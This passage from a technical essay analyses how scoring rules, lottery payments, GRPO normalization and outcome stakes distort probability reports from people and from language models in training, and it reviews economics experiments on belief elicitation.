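This protects the score from any fixed transformation of the rewards. Suppose the code takes the square root of every quadratic score before the update. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the best report falls to 0.65. With lottery rewards, the square root of 0 is 0 and the square root of 1 is 1, so nothing changes. For a general transformation f, the average reward becomes

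f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]·s.

This is a straight line in s, and as long as f(1) is above f(0), the honest report is still best.

Paying in chances of a prize makes the reward noisier. For a given report and outcome, the original score s is fixed, whereas the lottery reward has a variance of s(1 − s). If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.7 earns only 0.01 more on average than a report of 0.6. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 340 outcomes if both reports were scored on the same questions. With a separate random draw for each reward, it would take about 12,000.

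The protection covers only transformations applied to each reward separately. The risk-seeking objective of Jiang and colleagues averages exp(β·R) over the responses to one question and then takes a logarithm. This objective should leave forecasts of events almost undistorted when the rewards are ordinary scores. But with lottery rewards, the logarithm applies to the share of responses that won, which distorts the incentive. At β = 4, the best forecast for a true probability of 0.7 falls to about 0.63.

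### Why a lottery does not repair GRPO

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is not a fixed transformation either, because the divisor depends on the other rewards in the group. Suppose that all the responses in a large group report roughly r, and that each has its own random draw. If the event happens, a share s₁ = 1 − (1 − r)² of them win. If it does not, the share is s₀ = 1 − r². A set of zeros and ones with a share s of ones has a standard deviation of √[s(1 − s)]. In Ye and colleagues' formula, this gives

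target odds = [p/(1 − p)] · √[s₀(1 − s₀)] / √[s₁(1 − s₁)].

Take a true probability of 0.7 and a model that already reports 0.7. The standard deviation is 0.29 if the event happens and 0.50 if it does not, so the target is 0.80 and training pushes the reports up. The target rises with them, but more slowly, and the two meet when

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)]² · (1 + r)/(2 − r).

When the true probability p is 0.7, the solution is a report of 0.904. For 0.6 it is 0.76, and for 0.8 it is 0.97. With ordinary scores there is no such solution, and reports go to the highest or lowest number available, as in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. The lottery therefore keeps reports from going to these extremes, but the model is still badly overconfident.

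Smaller groups produce less distortion, and a group of two produces none, because the average normalized reward is then proportional to the difference between the two responses' chances of winning. The table gives the report at which training settles when the true probability is 0.7. The figures are calculations, not experimental results, and assume that the reports are tightly clustered and that the small constant ε is negligible.

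| Responses in the group | Report at which training settles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.83 |
| very many | 0.90 |

Using the same random value of K for all the responses to a question removes the distortion in groups of any size. Two responses then get different rewards only if K falls between their squared errors, and the probability of this equals the difference between their scores.

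To see why this works, arrange the reports from lowest to highest. If K separates them at some point, the reports above that point win if the event happens, and the reports below it win if it does not. The normalized rewards have the same size in both cases but opposite signs. The average direction of training therefore depends only on how often each case occurs. For two neighbouring reports a < b, the upper side gains on average if

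p·[S₁(b) − S₁(a)] > (1 − p)·[S₀(a) − S₀(b)],

which is the condition for b to have a higher expected score than a. In the earlier group that reported 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the average normalized reward is now +0.012 for 0.7 and −0.012 for each of the other two.

Sharing the draw also reduces the noise, so comparing reports of 0.6 and 0.7 takes about 3,500 outcomes instead of 12,000. But in many groups every response gets the same reward, so the update is zero. If the true probability is 0.7 and all the reports lie between 0.65 and 0.75, the rewards differ in only about 8% of groups.

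No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on a randomized proper score, with either kind of draw. Wu, Liu and colleagues came closest when they tried to train a model with random thresholds. The attempt failed, which they blame on the noise from sampling the thresholds. Their prompts revealed the threshold, and the model only had to answer or abstain. It would have been the matching method if the threshold had been hidden and the model had stated a confidence. The reward they eventually used is averaged over all thresholds, and it has the same incentives as the matching method without its random draws.

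For most developers, a lottery reward is probably not worth the added noise, because a model's risk attitude in training comes from the code, and they can delete any nonlinear step they find there. The lottery would be more useful to someone who supplies rewards to a training service but cannot see how the service uses them.

### A lottery in the prompt

Offering a lottery in a prompt avoids the need to estimate the model's utility function, which for Llama 3.1 8B seemed to change with the layout of the question. The model only has to prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. If it doesn't care about the prize or doesn't believe it's real, a lottery is no better than points.

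*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models meet the conditions. The researchers tested models on four axioms of expected utility and found that those that reason before answering complied more often. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities. When the researchers told it to act frightened, it gave even high probabilities very little weight. Paying by lottery should still work despite this distortion, provided that the model still prefers better odds and combines the chances before weighting them.

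The same model strongly preferred known odds, mostly choosing a bet with a known 50% chance of winning over an equivalent one with unknown odds. In a matching list, such a model would probably switch to the known chance too early and appear less confident than it is. The same preference could pull reports toward 0.5 under the binarized rule, because a report of 0.5 always gives a known 75% chance of winning.

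Researchers already use prompts that resemble one row of a matching list. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) first asks a model for the probability of an event, with no payoffs in the prompt, and averages five answers. Separate prompts then offer choices such as a sure 100 or a larger reward if the event happens. For a threshold of 25%, the larger reward is 400. A risk-averse model would give up the sure 100 only if its probability were high enough above 25%, so its choice reflects both its belief and its risk aversion. Replacing the sure 100 with a 25% chance of 400 would remove the effect of risk aversion, since both options would then offer the same prize.

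The size of a bet also can't be read directly as a probability, because a bold model may bet more than a cautious one with the same belief. It does help to rank answers. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their answers. Answers backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny bets were right much less often.

Offering the same model both kinds of payment would show whether risk attitude affects its reports. In the urn test described earlier, 75 of the 100 balls are red. A model that pursues points with θ = 0.01 should report about 0.55 when the quadratic rule pays up to 1,000 points, but 0.75 when the same score sets its chance of winning 1,000 points. If it reports 0.55 both times, the curvature of its utility function is not the cause of the low report.

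The linear payment, proposed earlier to detect a model that ignores payoffs, can also be run as a lottery in which the model wins a prize with chance r if the ball is red and 1 − r if it is blue. Any model that acts to win the prize and interprets the offer correctly should then report 1, whatever its attitude to risk.

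## How lottery payment has worked with human subjects

In theory, people paid in chances of a prize should choose as if they were risk neutral. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995), in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, tested this by having subjects choose between gambles and state how much gambles were worth to them. One group earned money, while the other earned lottery tickets that raised the chance of winning the larger of two prizes. The ticket group departed further from risk-neutral behaviour than the money group did. The gap widened when subjects could easily see each gamble's average payoff and a measure of its spread, even though ticket earners needed only the average.

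Later tests gave the method more support. *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2013) reduced the experiment to a single choice. Subjects were generally risk averse when playing for money and moved significantly towards risk neutrality when playing for tickets. But such a shift can still leave many people far from risk neutral. *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021) used two standard tests of risk attitude and found that, depending on the test, fewer than half of the participants behaved as if risk neutral.

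### Binarized against quadratic payment

Hossain and Okui compared their binarized rule with the ordinary quadratic rule in an experiment with 153 students in Japan. Each student saw how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, then reported the probability of an event such as drawing a red ball. After ten practice rounds, they made one paid report under each rule. With reports in percentage points, the average squared error was 106 under the binarized rule and 170 under the quadratic rule. The square roots of these averages are 10.3 and 13.0, so the typical error fell by less than 3 points. Hossain and Okui describe the improvement as 8 points, which is the square root of the difference between the two averages.

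Students who were more risk-averse gave reports closer to 50% under the quadratic rule, though the evidence was fairly weak. Under the binarized rule, risk attitude made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten forecasts. In theory, even risk-averse people should give the same answers under both rules in that task, and the students' answers did not differ significantly.

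Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout also tested beliefs whose true probabilities the subjects did not know. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (2012), they paid one group in money under the quadratic rule and used the same scores to set another group's chance of winning $50. The difference between the groups' reports was consistent with risk aversion distorting the second group's reports less. On average, the second group's reports also matched the beliefs that the researchers inferred for the first group after correcting for risk attitude. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues studied whole distributions of beliefs, where risk aversion should matter little, in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* (2014). They predicted that lottery payment would make no difference, and their laboratory results supported the prediction.

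Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the urn experiment with 120 participants in Melbourne. Hossain and Okui's students had read about both rules before reporting, which might have revealed what the researchers hoped to find, so Erkal and colleagues tested the rules on separate groups. They also kept every observation. They say Hossain and Okui had dropped the least accurate 5%, along with any report that missed by more than 20 points unless it lay between the true probability and one half.

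The table covers urns with 10, 25, 75 or 90 red balls out of 100.

| Risk attitude in a separate task | Average error, binarized | Average error, quadratic | Average distance from 0.5, binarized | Average distance from 0.5, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Neutral | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Seeking | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Only the risk-averse subjects' reports differed significantly between the two rules. Theory predicts that difference, but it also predicts that risk-seeking subjects will give less accurate reports, further from one half, under the quadratic rule. Their reports were further from one half but no less accurate, though with only 17 risk-seeking subjects the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Honest reports would have been 0.325 from one half on average. All three groups' reports were much closer to one half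 than that under the binarized rule, so something other than risk aversion was pulling them in that direction.

### Telling people what they stand to win

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the payment itself was responsible. They call a method behaviourally incentive compatible if its incentives lead people to report honestly in practice, and they propose two minimum conditions. Information about the incentives should make honest reports more common, and most people who choose directly among the possible payoffs should pick the one that is best according to the theory.

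For the first condition, they recruited about 60 students in Pittsburgh for each version of the experiment. A computer chose between a red urn and a blue one, and the screen stated the chance that it would choose red, such as 8 in 10. The student then reported that probability on a slider, with an $8 prize at stake. Because the right answer was on the screen, the researchers did not have to guess what anyone believed. (Students also made two later guesses after seeing balls from the chosen urn, which did require some calculation.)

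Every student read that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else they learned:

- With full information, the screen showed the chance of winning for each urn as the student moved the slider, and students saw the chance they had earned after each round.
- A second group had all this and a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning.
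- A third group read a short description of how random draws would decide the prize, without any figures for the chance of winning.
- A fourth group learned nothing more about how the payment worked.

The researchers counted any report that differed from the stated probability as false. The last two columns divide the false reports for probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, leaving out those on the opposite side of 0.5 from the stated probability.

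| Information | False reports, probability 0.5 | False reports, other probabilities | Towards 0.5 | Towards the nearer of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full, with calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description only | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| None | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Across all probabilities, students with full information misreported 41.5% of the time, and their false reports were off by 17 points on average. Only 15% of them reported the stated probability every time, compared with 50% of those who knew nothing about the payoffs. *Belief Elicitation*, a working paper by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), had already highlighted the error rate above 40% and the 15% figure.

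A fifth group started without payoff details but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When the stated probability was not one half, 27.5% of the reports in the last two rounds moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards the centre. Danz and colleagues treat the rise in false reports as further evidence of a pull towards the centre, but their own figures don't support that interpretation.

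### Why errors lean towards one half

Suppose the chance of red is 0.8. An honest report wins the prize 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% of the time if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 lowers the first chance to 91% and raises the second to 51%. Weighted by the probabilities of red and blue, the loss is 4 points and the gain is 3, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. A student who overlooks the weighting and compares a loss of 5 points with a gain of 15 may conclude that 0.7 is better. With an $8 prize, this mistake costs 8 cents on average.

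A different proper scoring rule would not remove this temptation, because every smooth proper rule has the same asymmetry, as Healy and Kagel point out in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. If someone believes an event has a probability of 0.8, moving their report slightly towards 0.5 must gain them four times as much if the event doesn't happen as it loses them if it does. Otherwise the honest report would not give them the highest expected score.

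To test the second condition, Danz and colleagues removed the question about probability. They gave 162 people a list of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, such as one with a 96% chance of winning and one with a 36% chance. Each person chose a pair, knowing the chance that its red ticket would be the one that counted. When that chance was 20%, 51% of people chose a pair with more equal chances of winning than the best pair, and 20% chose one with less equal chances, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When the red ticket's chance of counting was 30%, at most 43% did. This group wasn't told which choice was best, so the task was harder in one respect. But nobody had to state a probability, so confusion about that question can't explain their choices.

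Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the errors either, because with a single fixed prize even someone who dislikes risk should want the best chance of winning it. The researchers also measured risk attitudes separately, and these did not predict who misreported or whose reports leaned towards the centre. One student said they had mostly stayed near 50–50 because they were averse to risk and it paid the $8 three times in four whichever urn was chosen. This made the chance of winning the same for either urn, but the student would still receive either $8 or nothing. When the stated probability was 0.8, an honest report would have won the $8 more often.

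Some people may prefer similar chances in both cases, even after someone explains the arithmetic. That preference would violate expected utility theory, but it would not be a miscalculation. The results with the calculator give a rough idea of how much each explanation matters. Danz and colleagues attribute about 25% of the false reports for probabilities other than one half to students' failure to combine the chances, 37% to other features of the payoffs, and 38% to causes unrelated to payoff information. The 37% could include both students who preferred to hedge and students who had a calculator but didn't use it well. Students who did better on a test of cognitive reflection made fewer false reports, but only in the group with the calculator.

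Misreading may also explain some of the caution under the ordinary quadratic rule that economists had attributed to risk aversion. In an online test with 60 people per group, Danz and colleagues found that 39.2% of reports were false when people saw the quadratic payoffs and 25.6% were false when they did not. Risk attitudes again did not predict the errors. However, Erkal and colleagues found that risk-averse subjects distorted their reports most under that rule, so misreading and risk aversion may both contribute.

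The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people estimate their chance of ranking first in a group of four. When participants were not given payoff details, men rated their chance 15 percentage points higher than women with similar performance did. With the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. It shrank because men's estimates had been further from the centre and so moved more. Danz and colleagues also reviewed studies that used the binarized rule, and found that about 70% had given participants some numerical information about the payoffs.

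### Replications and replies

In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. They checked the analysis but did not repeat the experiment. In *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) planned a new test with 140 people at a conference, using the known odds of the UK National Lottery, but only eight took part.

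Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson broadened their claim in a 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, which concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports. According to the review's data files, its figures draw on their own 2022 study and three earlier ones, including studies by Hossain and Okui and by Erkal and colleagues. The review therefore partly reinterprets experiments that had seemed to support the binarized rule. The earlier results are compatible with the review's conclusion, because a rule can produce better reports than the quadratic rule and still produce worse reports than telling subjects nothing about payoffs.

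Healy and Kagel are more optimistic. They tested 307 people at Ohio State University alone and in pairs, with some starting in pairs, and read the pairs' chat messages to see what they believed and whether they tried to game the payment. When 12 of 20 balls were red, 96.6% of individuals under the binarized rule correctly reported 60%, compared with 92.1% of those who had no payoff details. For a coin toss, 84.8% were correct under the binarized rule and 93.7% without payoff details. The correct answers to both questions are at or near one half, where Danz and colleagues found the weakest pull, but the 15.2% error rate for the coin toss under the binarized rule was still lower than the 24.6% in Pittsburgh.

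The interface may account for some of the difference. The Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider as the payoff figures changed beside it, while Healy and Kagel's students typed a number. Healy and Kagel also ran an online version of the Pittsburgh experiment, with about 100 people in each of five groups, and concluded that the results are sensitive to the interface.

The chats showed few attempts at manipulation. Eight of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule departed from a belief they had stated, compared with three of the 61 under the list version of the matching method. On hard questions, most errors seemed to come from confusion. When pairs had to update a probability after two draws from a jar, over 90% got it wrong under every method.

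Healy and Kagel then tried a lottery version of the linear payment, under which someone who believes 60% should report 100%. About 90% of individuals still reported 60%, although the researchers had not told them that honesty would benefit them. On another question, one pair noticed that reporting 100% would raise their chance of winning from 52% to 60%, and did so. Since most people were honest even when it lowered their chance of winning, their honesty under a proper rule is weak evidence that they understood the rule or that it motivated them.

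Healy and Kagel recommend the list of choices, with an explanation in the instructions but no payoff figures on the decision screen. In each row, people only choose the better of two options, so they never have to combine the chance of the event with the chance on a ticket. In *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (2012), Hao and Houser found a similar advantage for their "clock" over asking people to state the number directly. With enough naive participants, the clock measured beliefs more accurately, partly because it screened out some naive answers and partly because more people followed the best strategy.

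Experimenters can also tell subjects less about the payment. In the Pittsburgh study, the short description without figures worked about as well as no details at all, and only one of the 60 students in the group without details asked for them afterwards. But Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this, because incentives are supposed to encourage honesty, and here people are more honest when they don't know what the incentives are. They suggest asking for less precision instead, for example by having people name the outcome they consider most likely and paying them only if it occurs. A mistake then costs more, and people can't hedge by choosing a middle option.

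A researcher could also drop the incentive. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared a plain question with the binarized rule and the matching method. Both payment methods required much more mental effort than the plain question. 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that neither improved average accuracy, and that the binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than the plain question. People who were good with numbers made smaller errors under the matching method, but not under the binarized rule.

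### Misreading a payment and disliking risk

Someone who reports 0.7 for a known probability of 0.8 may dislike risk or may have combined the payoffs wrongly. We can't tell which from that report alone, but changing the payment should affect the report differently in each case. The table gives the predictions for a reporter with exponential utility who understands the payoffs, and for a risk-neutral reporter who gives the unlikely case too much weight. Both start with the ordinary quadratic payment in money.

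| Change | Risk-averse reporter | Reporter who misreads the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Use the score as a chance of winning a prize | Reports honestly | Still shades the report |
| Multiply the payments by ten | Shades more | Shades as before |
| Show the average payment for each report | Shades as before | Shades less |

Measuring θ from choices between simple gambles would help with the first reporter but not the second, whose θ is zero. A risk-aversion formula also fits the Pittsburgh errors poorly. Danz and colleagues fitted a model in which each report is a weighted average of the true probability and one half, so that 0.8 becomes 0.71 and 0.7 becomes 0.67. Under the quadratic rule with scores from 0 to 1, the first shift would require a θ of about 1.1 and the second a θ of about 0.4. A correction curve drawn from reports on known probabilities could correct both shifts, because it doesn't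 depend on why people misreport, as long as they misread the payment the same way when they don't know the probability.

The same distinction applies to the urn test for a language model. Suppose researchers show the model its chances of winning under the binarized rule separately for red and blue, and it reports 0.6. They could repeat the question with the overall chance listed beside each possible report. If the model then reported 0.75, which has the highest overall chance, that would suggest it was trying to win the prize but had combined the two chances wrongly. Researchers would then be wrong to adjust its other reports for risk aversion.

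## When the reporter has a stake in the event

So far, the reporter's only payoff from the event has been the score. But the investor's analyst might also own shares in the project, and could then use the report as insurance, because a low report pays best if the project fails and the shares lose value.

Kadane and Winkler analysed this problem in a 1988 paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted under its original title, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. A stake is anything the reporter gains or loses from the event itself, apart from the score. If the analyst gains an extra Δ when the project succeeds, expected utility is

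p·U(S₁ + Δ) + (1 − p)·U(S₀).

For a risk-neutral analyst, the stake adds p·Δ to expected income whatever the report, so honesty is still best. If U is concave, the stake makes further money less valuable after a success than after a failure. The analyst therefore moves income towards failure by reporting a lower probability. With exponential utility and the quadratic rule, scored from 0 to 1, the best report satisfies

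logit r = logit p − θ(Δ + 2r − 1).

The table gives the best reports for an analyst whose belief is 0.75, when θ = 0.01 and the investor pays up to 100.

| Extra income if the project succeeds | Best report |
|---|---|
| −100 | 0.81 |
| −50 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.52 |

The analyst who loses 50 from a success reports honestly. At a report of 0.75, the score is 50 higher after a success than after a failure. This offsets the stake, so the analyst has no risk to insure against.

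Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that under every proper rule for a yes-or-no event, a risk-averse reporter shades the report towards the point where total income is the same whether or not the event happens. Without a stake, that point is 1/2 under the usual rules. With a stake of Δ, it is (1 − Δ)/2 under the quadratic rule with a maximum payment of 1. Once the stake reaches 1, no report between 0 and 1 equalizes income, and the reporter understates every belief.

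### Small payments and lotteries

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, argued that one could ignore the curvature of an expert's utility function if the payments were small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that this is not enough. The expert's other wealth must also be independent of the event. As the investor's payments shrink towards zero, the formula above becomes

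logit r = logit p − θΔ.

An analyst with a belief of 0.75 and shares that gain 50 would report about 0.65, however small the payment.

Paying the reporter in chances to win a prize doesn't help if the stake is still in money. Winning a prize M raises utility by U(Δ + M) − U(Δ) if the project succeeds and by U(M) − U(0) if it fails. Under exponential utility, the first gain is e^(−θΔ) times the second, so the prize is worth less after a success. The best report is again about 0.65, whatever the size of the prize. A lottery can even make a report worse, as it does for the analyst who loses 50 from a success, who reports honestly under the quadratic payment but reports 0.83 under the lottery.

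Prediction markets can create stakes through their own rules. In a market scoring rule, each forecaster earns a proper score and pays the previous forecaster's score. That payment depends on the event, so everyone after the first forecaster has a stake. With exponential utility and quadratic scores,

logit r = logit p − 2θ(r − r₀),

where r₀ is the previous forecast. The shading is now towards r₀. At θ = 1, a forecaster who believes 0.9 and finds the market at 0.8 moves it only to 0.88.

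### When the reporter can also bet

A reporter who can bet on the event chooses the size of their own stake in it. Suppose the investor gives the analyst 50 and lets them bet any part of it on success at even odds. If the analyst lowers their report from 0.6 to 0.59, they lose 0.81 after a success and gain 1.19 after a failure. If they also bet one more unit, they gain 1 after a success and lose 1 after a failure. Together, the two changes earn them 0.19 either way. A similar trade guarantees a gain at any report other than 0.5, so an analyst who can still adjust the bet in either direction should report 0.5.

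Armantier and Treich prove this for bets at any odds. If a winning bet earns k times the amount staked, the report is 1/(1 + k) over a range of beliefs. With θ = 0.01 and even odds, the analyst reports 0.5 for any belief from 0.50 to 0.73. Within that range, the belief can be inferred from the bet but not from the report, since the analyst bets 20 with a belief of 0.6 and 42 with a belief of 0.7. An analyst with a belief of 0.75 bets all 50 and reports 0.52.

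The reporter therefore reports the odds on offer instead of their own belief. This may be why the most extreme results in Kadane and Winkler's 1988 paper come from an example with a market at equilibrium.

### The experiment in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in 2009 with 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Each person judged each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice by choosing one of 149 pairs of payments set by a quadratic rule. The experimenters then drew one event and paid people according to their choices for it. In the control group, the most a person could earn was 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than an average month's starting salary for a graduate. A third group saw the larger payments but received a flat fee instead.

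Two groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. The last two groups received 2,000 francs that they could bet on the event, and winning bets returned two or four times the amount bet.

The researchers fitted a curve to each group's reports. The first column of figures shows the probability at which reports were accurate. The second gives the slope of the curve there, which would be 1 for honest reports. The last column is calculated from the curve. All figures are for the simplest dice events.

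| Group | Accurate at | Slope there | Report for a probability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Payments ten times larger | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Hypothetical payments | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Bonus of 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Bonus of 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Bets that double | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Bets that quadruple | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Larger payments made the reports much less accurate. This is good evidence of risk aversion, because someone who merely misread the payoffs would have shaded their reports equally in both groups. However, the effect was smaller than constant absolute risk aversion (exponential utility) predicts. To explain the reports for a probability of 0.9, θ would have to be about 0.8 in the control group and 4.4 with the larger payments, on a scale where the maximum payment is 1. θ therefore increases by a factor of between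 five and six, whereas exponential utility predicts a factor of ten.

The bonuses lowered reports, but by less than predicted. Reports should have been accurate at a probability of 0.25 with the smaller bonus, and too low at every probability with the larger one. For a probability of 0.9, the predicted reports with θ = 0.8 are 0.79 under the smaller bonus and 0.60 under the larger. The fitted curve matches the first prediction but gives 0.74 for the larger bonus.

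People also hedged less than they should have. Those who bet more on an event tended to distort their report more, but the reports never became flat. On average, people bet something even on unlikely events and kept some money back on likely ones.

Risk aversion can't fully explain these data. Reports were further from the true probabilities for events that involved adding two dice or combining a coin toss with a roll than for simple events with the same probabilities. In the control group, the slope fell from 0.74 for simple events to about 0.49 for sums and 0.56 for coin-and-roll events. A correction curve based on simple dice statements would therefore undercorrect reports on harder questions.

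The people with hypothetical payments gave the least biased but noisiest reports. Armantier and Treich suggest that researchers who can tolerate noise might prefer not to offer a financial reward when respondents are likely to have a stake in the event.

### Stakes that nobody can observe

If the investor knows the analyst's shareholding and θ, they can calculate the analyst's belief from the report, but often they know neither. According to Armantier and Treich, Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that experimenters who cannot observe a person's stakes cannot recover unbiased beliefs from the rates at which that person trades income between outcomes. This holds even if the experimenters know the person's utility function and run several experiments.

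Under exponential utility, every choice the analyst makes about payments tied to the project depends on the belief p and the stake Δ only through logit p − θΔ. An analyst with a belief of 0.75 and shares that gain 50 therefore makes the same choices as one with a belief of 0.65 and no shares. Changing the payments does not help distinguish them, because they would also respond identically to any new payments.

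The stake need not be money. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert who is sure that a candidate will win an election. She considers that outcome such a disaster that no payment would matter to her afterwards. Judging by her bets, she would seem to expect the candidate to lose. Economists call her utility state-dependent because the value of money to her depends on what happens.

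In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) gives an example in which risk neutrality isn't enough to reveal a person's belief. A man is paralysed and may recover. His wife is risk neutral and exactly indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. If money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers and can enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies a 75% chance.

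One way around the problem is to make the amounts to be won and lost so large that they outweigh any stake, which relies on utility having limits. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) and *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) both propose this. It is the opposite of de Finetti's advice, and Tsakas objects that it requires either enormous payments or hypothetical ones. Jaffray and Karni also propose a procedure that infers the stake from the person's choices, then corrects for it. Neither approach would work for exponential utility, because it has no lower limit and choices under it reveal only the combination above.

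Tsakas instead asks the wife about something in which she has no further stake. Suppose her husband is in a drug trial and has a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he recovers, she doesn't care which he received, so researchers can safely elicit her probability that it was the drug, first given that he recovers and then given that he stays paralysed. If her answers are 0.6 and 0.2, her overall probability of recovery, s, must satisfy 0.6s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.5, so s is 0.75. Bayes' rule then gives her probability of recovery as 0.9 with the drug and 0.6 with the placebo. The placebo figure is her belief about his recovery without the trial.

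The method assumes that she doesn't care how he recovered, which is more plausible than assuming that she has no stake in his recovery. But it needs a second event that is related to the first and has a known probability.

Robin Hanson proposed eliciting the probability that someone would reach by updating a known common prior with their private information. This replaces their personal belief as the target. Before receiving that information, the participants play an insurance game that moves lottery tickets between outcomes. In equilibrium, they then value tickets as if they were risk neutral, had no stake in the event and shared the known prior, so a proper score paid in tickets can elicit the updated probability. This would be hard to arrange for a language model, which has usually learned much of its information during training, before anyone could offer it the game.

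### A bonus for a correct answer

The bonus for a correct answer in RLCR, the training method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, is a stake of exactly 1 in the event that the model is rating. At a stated confidence of q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so for a reporter with exponential utility the best report satisfies

logit q = logit p − 2θq.

The following figures are calculations for a hypothetical reporter with θ = 1, not measurements of a trained model.

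| Belief that the answer is correct | Best report, confidence score alone | Best report, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.086 |
| 0.3 | 0.361 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.337 |
| 0.7 | 0.639 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.938 |

With the bonus, the reporter always shades its confidence downward, because a low stated confidence reduces the loss in the bad outcome, a wrong answer. A belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.475, which is below 1/2. Without a stake, the report could not cross 1/2. The reporter would still choose the answer most likely to be correct, because a correct answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one.

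Raising the bonus would discourage deliberately wrong answers, but it would also make a risk-averse reporter understate its confidence more. With a bonus of 2, such a reporter would report only 0.53 when its belief is 0.9.

A fixed stake doesn't distort the reports of a model trained on the plain average of the reward, because that objective is risk neutral. The stake would matter if a prompt described the reward to a model that was risk-averse about points, or if the training code applied a nonlinear function to the total reward. Jiang and colleagues' risk-seeking objective would push reports the other way. At β = 0.5, a model that is right half the time would do best by stating a confidence of 0.66, and one that is right 90% of the time by stating 0.96.

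A lottery removes the distortion only if it covers the whole reward. The combined reward runs from −1 to 1, so a designer could add 1, divide by 2 and use the result as the chance of winning a single prize. The overall chance is then

p·q + (1 − q²)/2,

which is highest at q = p. This is exactly the chance of winning under the matching method. One prize can therefore reward both accuracy and honest confidence.

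If the designer turns only the confidence score into a lottery and still pays the bonus separately, the reporter still has a stake in the event. With a prize and a bonus of 1 each and θ = 1, a belief of 0.9 leads to a report of 0.77, and a belief of 0.5 leads to a report of 0.27, which is lower than it would be without any lottery. Armantier and Treich note that for people, too, lottery payment works in theory only if the stakes are also paid in tickets.

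They also discuss paying for either the decision or the prediction, chosen at random, but never both. For a model, this would mean rewarding either the correct answer or the confidence score. The bonus would no longer affect the best report, although the ordinary shading towards 1/2 would remain.

### Approval as a stake

Approval from a user or rater can also be a stake. If people are pleased by a correct answer whatever confidence the model stated, their approval works like the bonus and is harmless under risk neutrality. Approval that depends on the stated confidence is a different problem.

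Suppose a rater likes confident answers and adds 0.2·q to the quadratic score. A risk-neutral model then does best by reporting p + 0.1, so it reports 0.8 when it believes 0.7. The total reward is no longer proper. Turning the total reward into a lottery wouldn't help, because a lottery only makes the reporter maximize the average reward, which still includes the rater's bonus.

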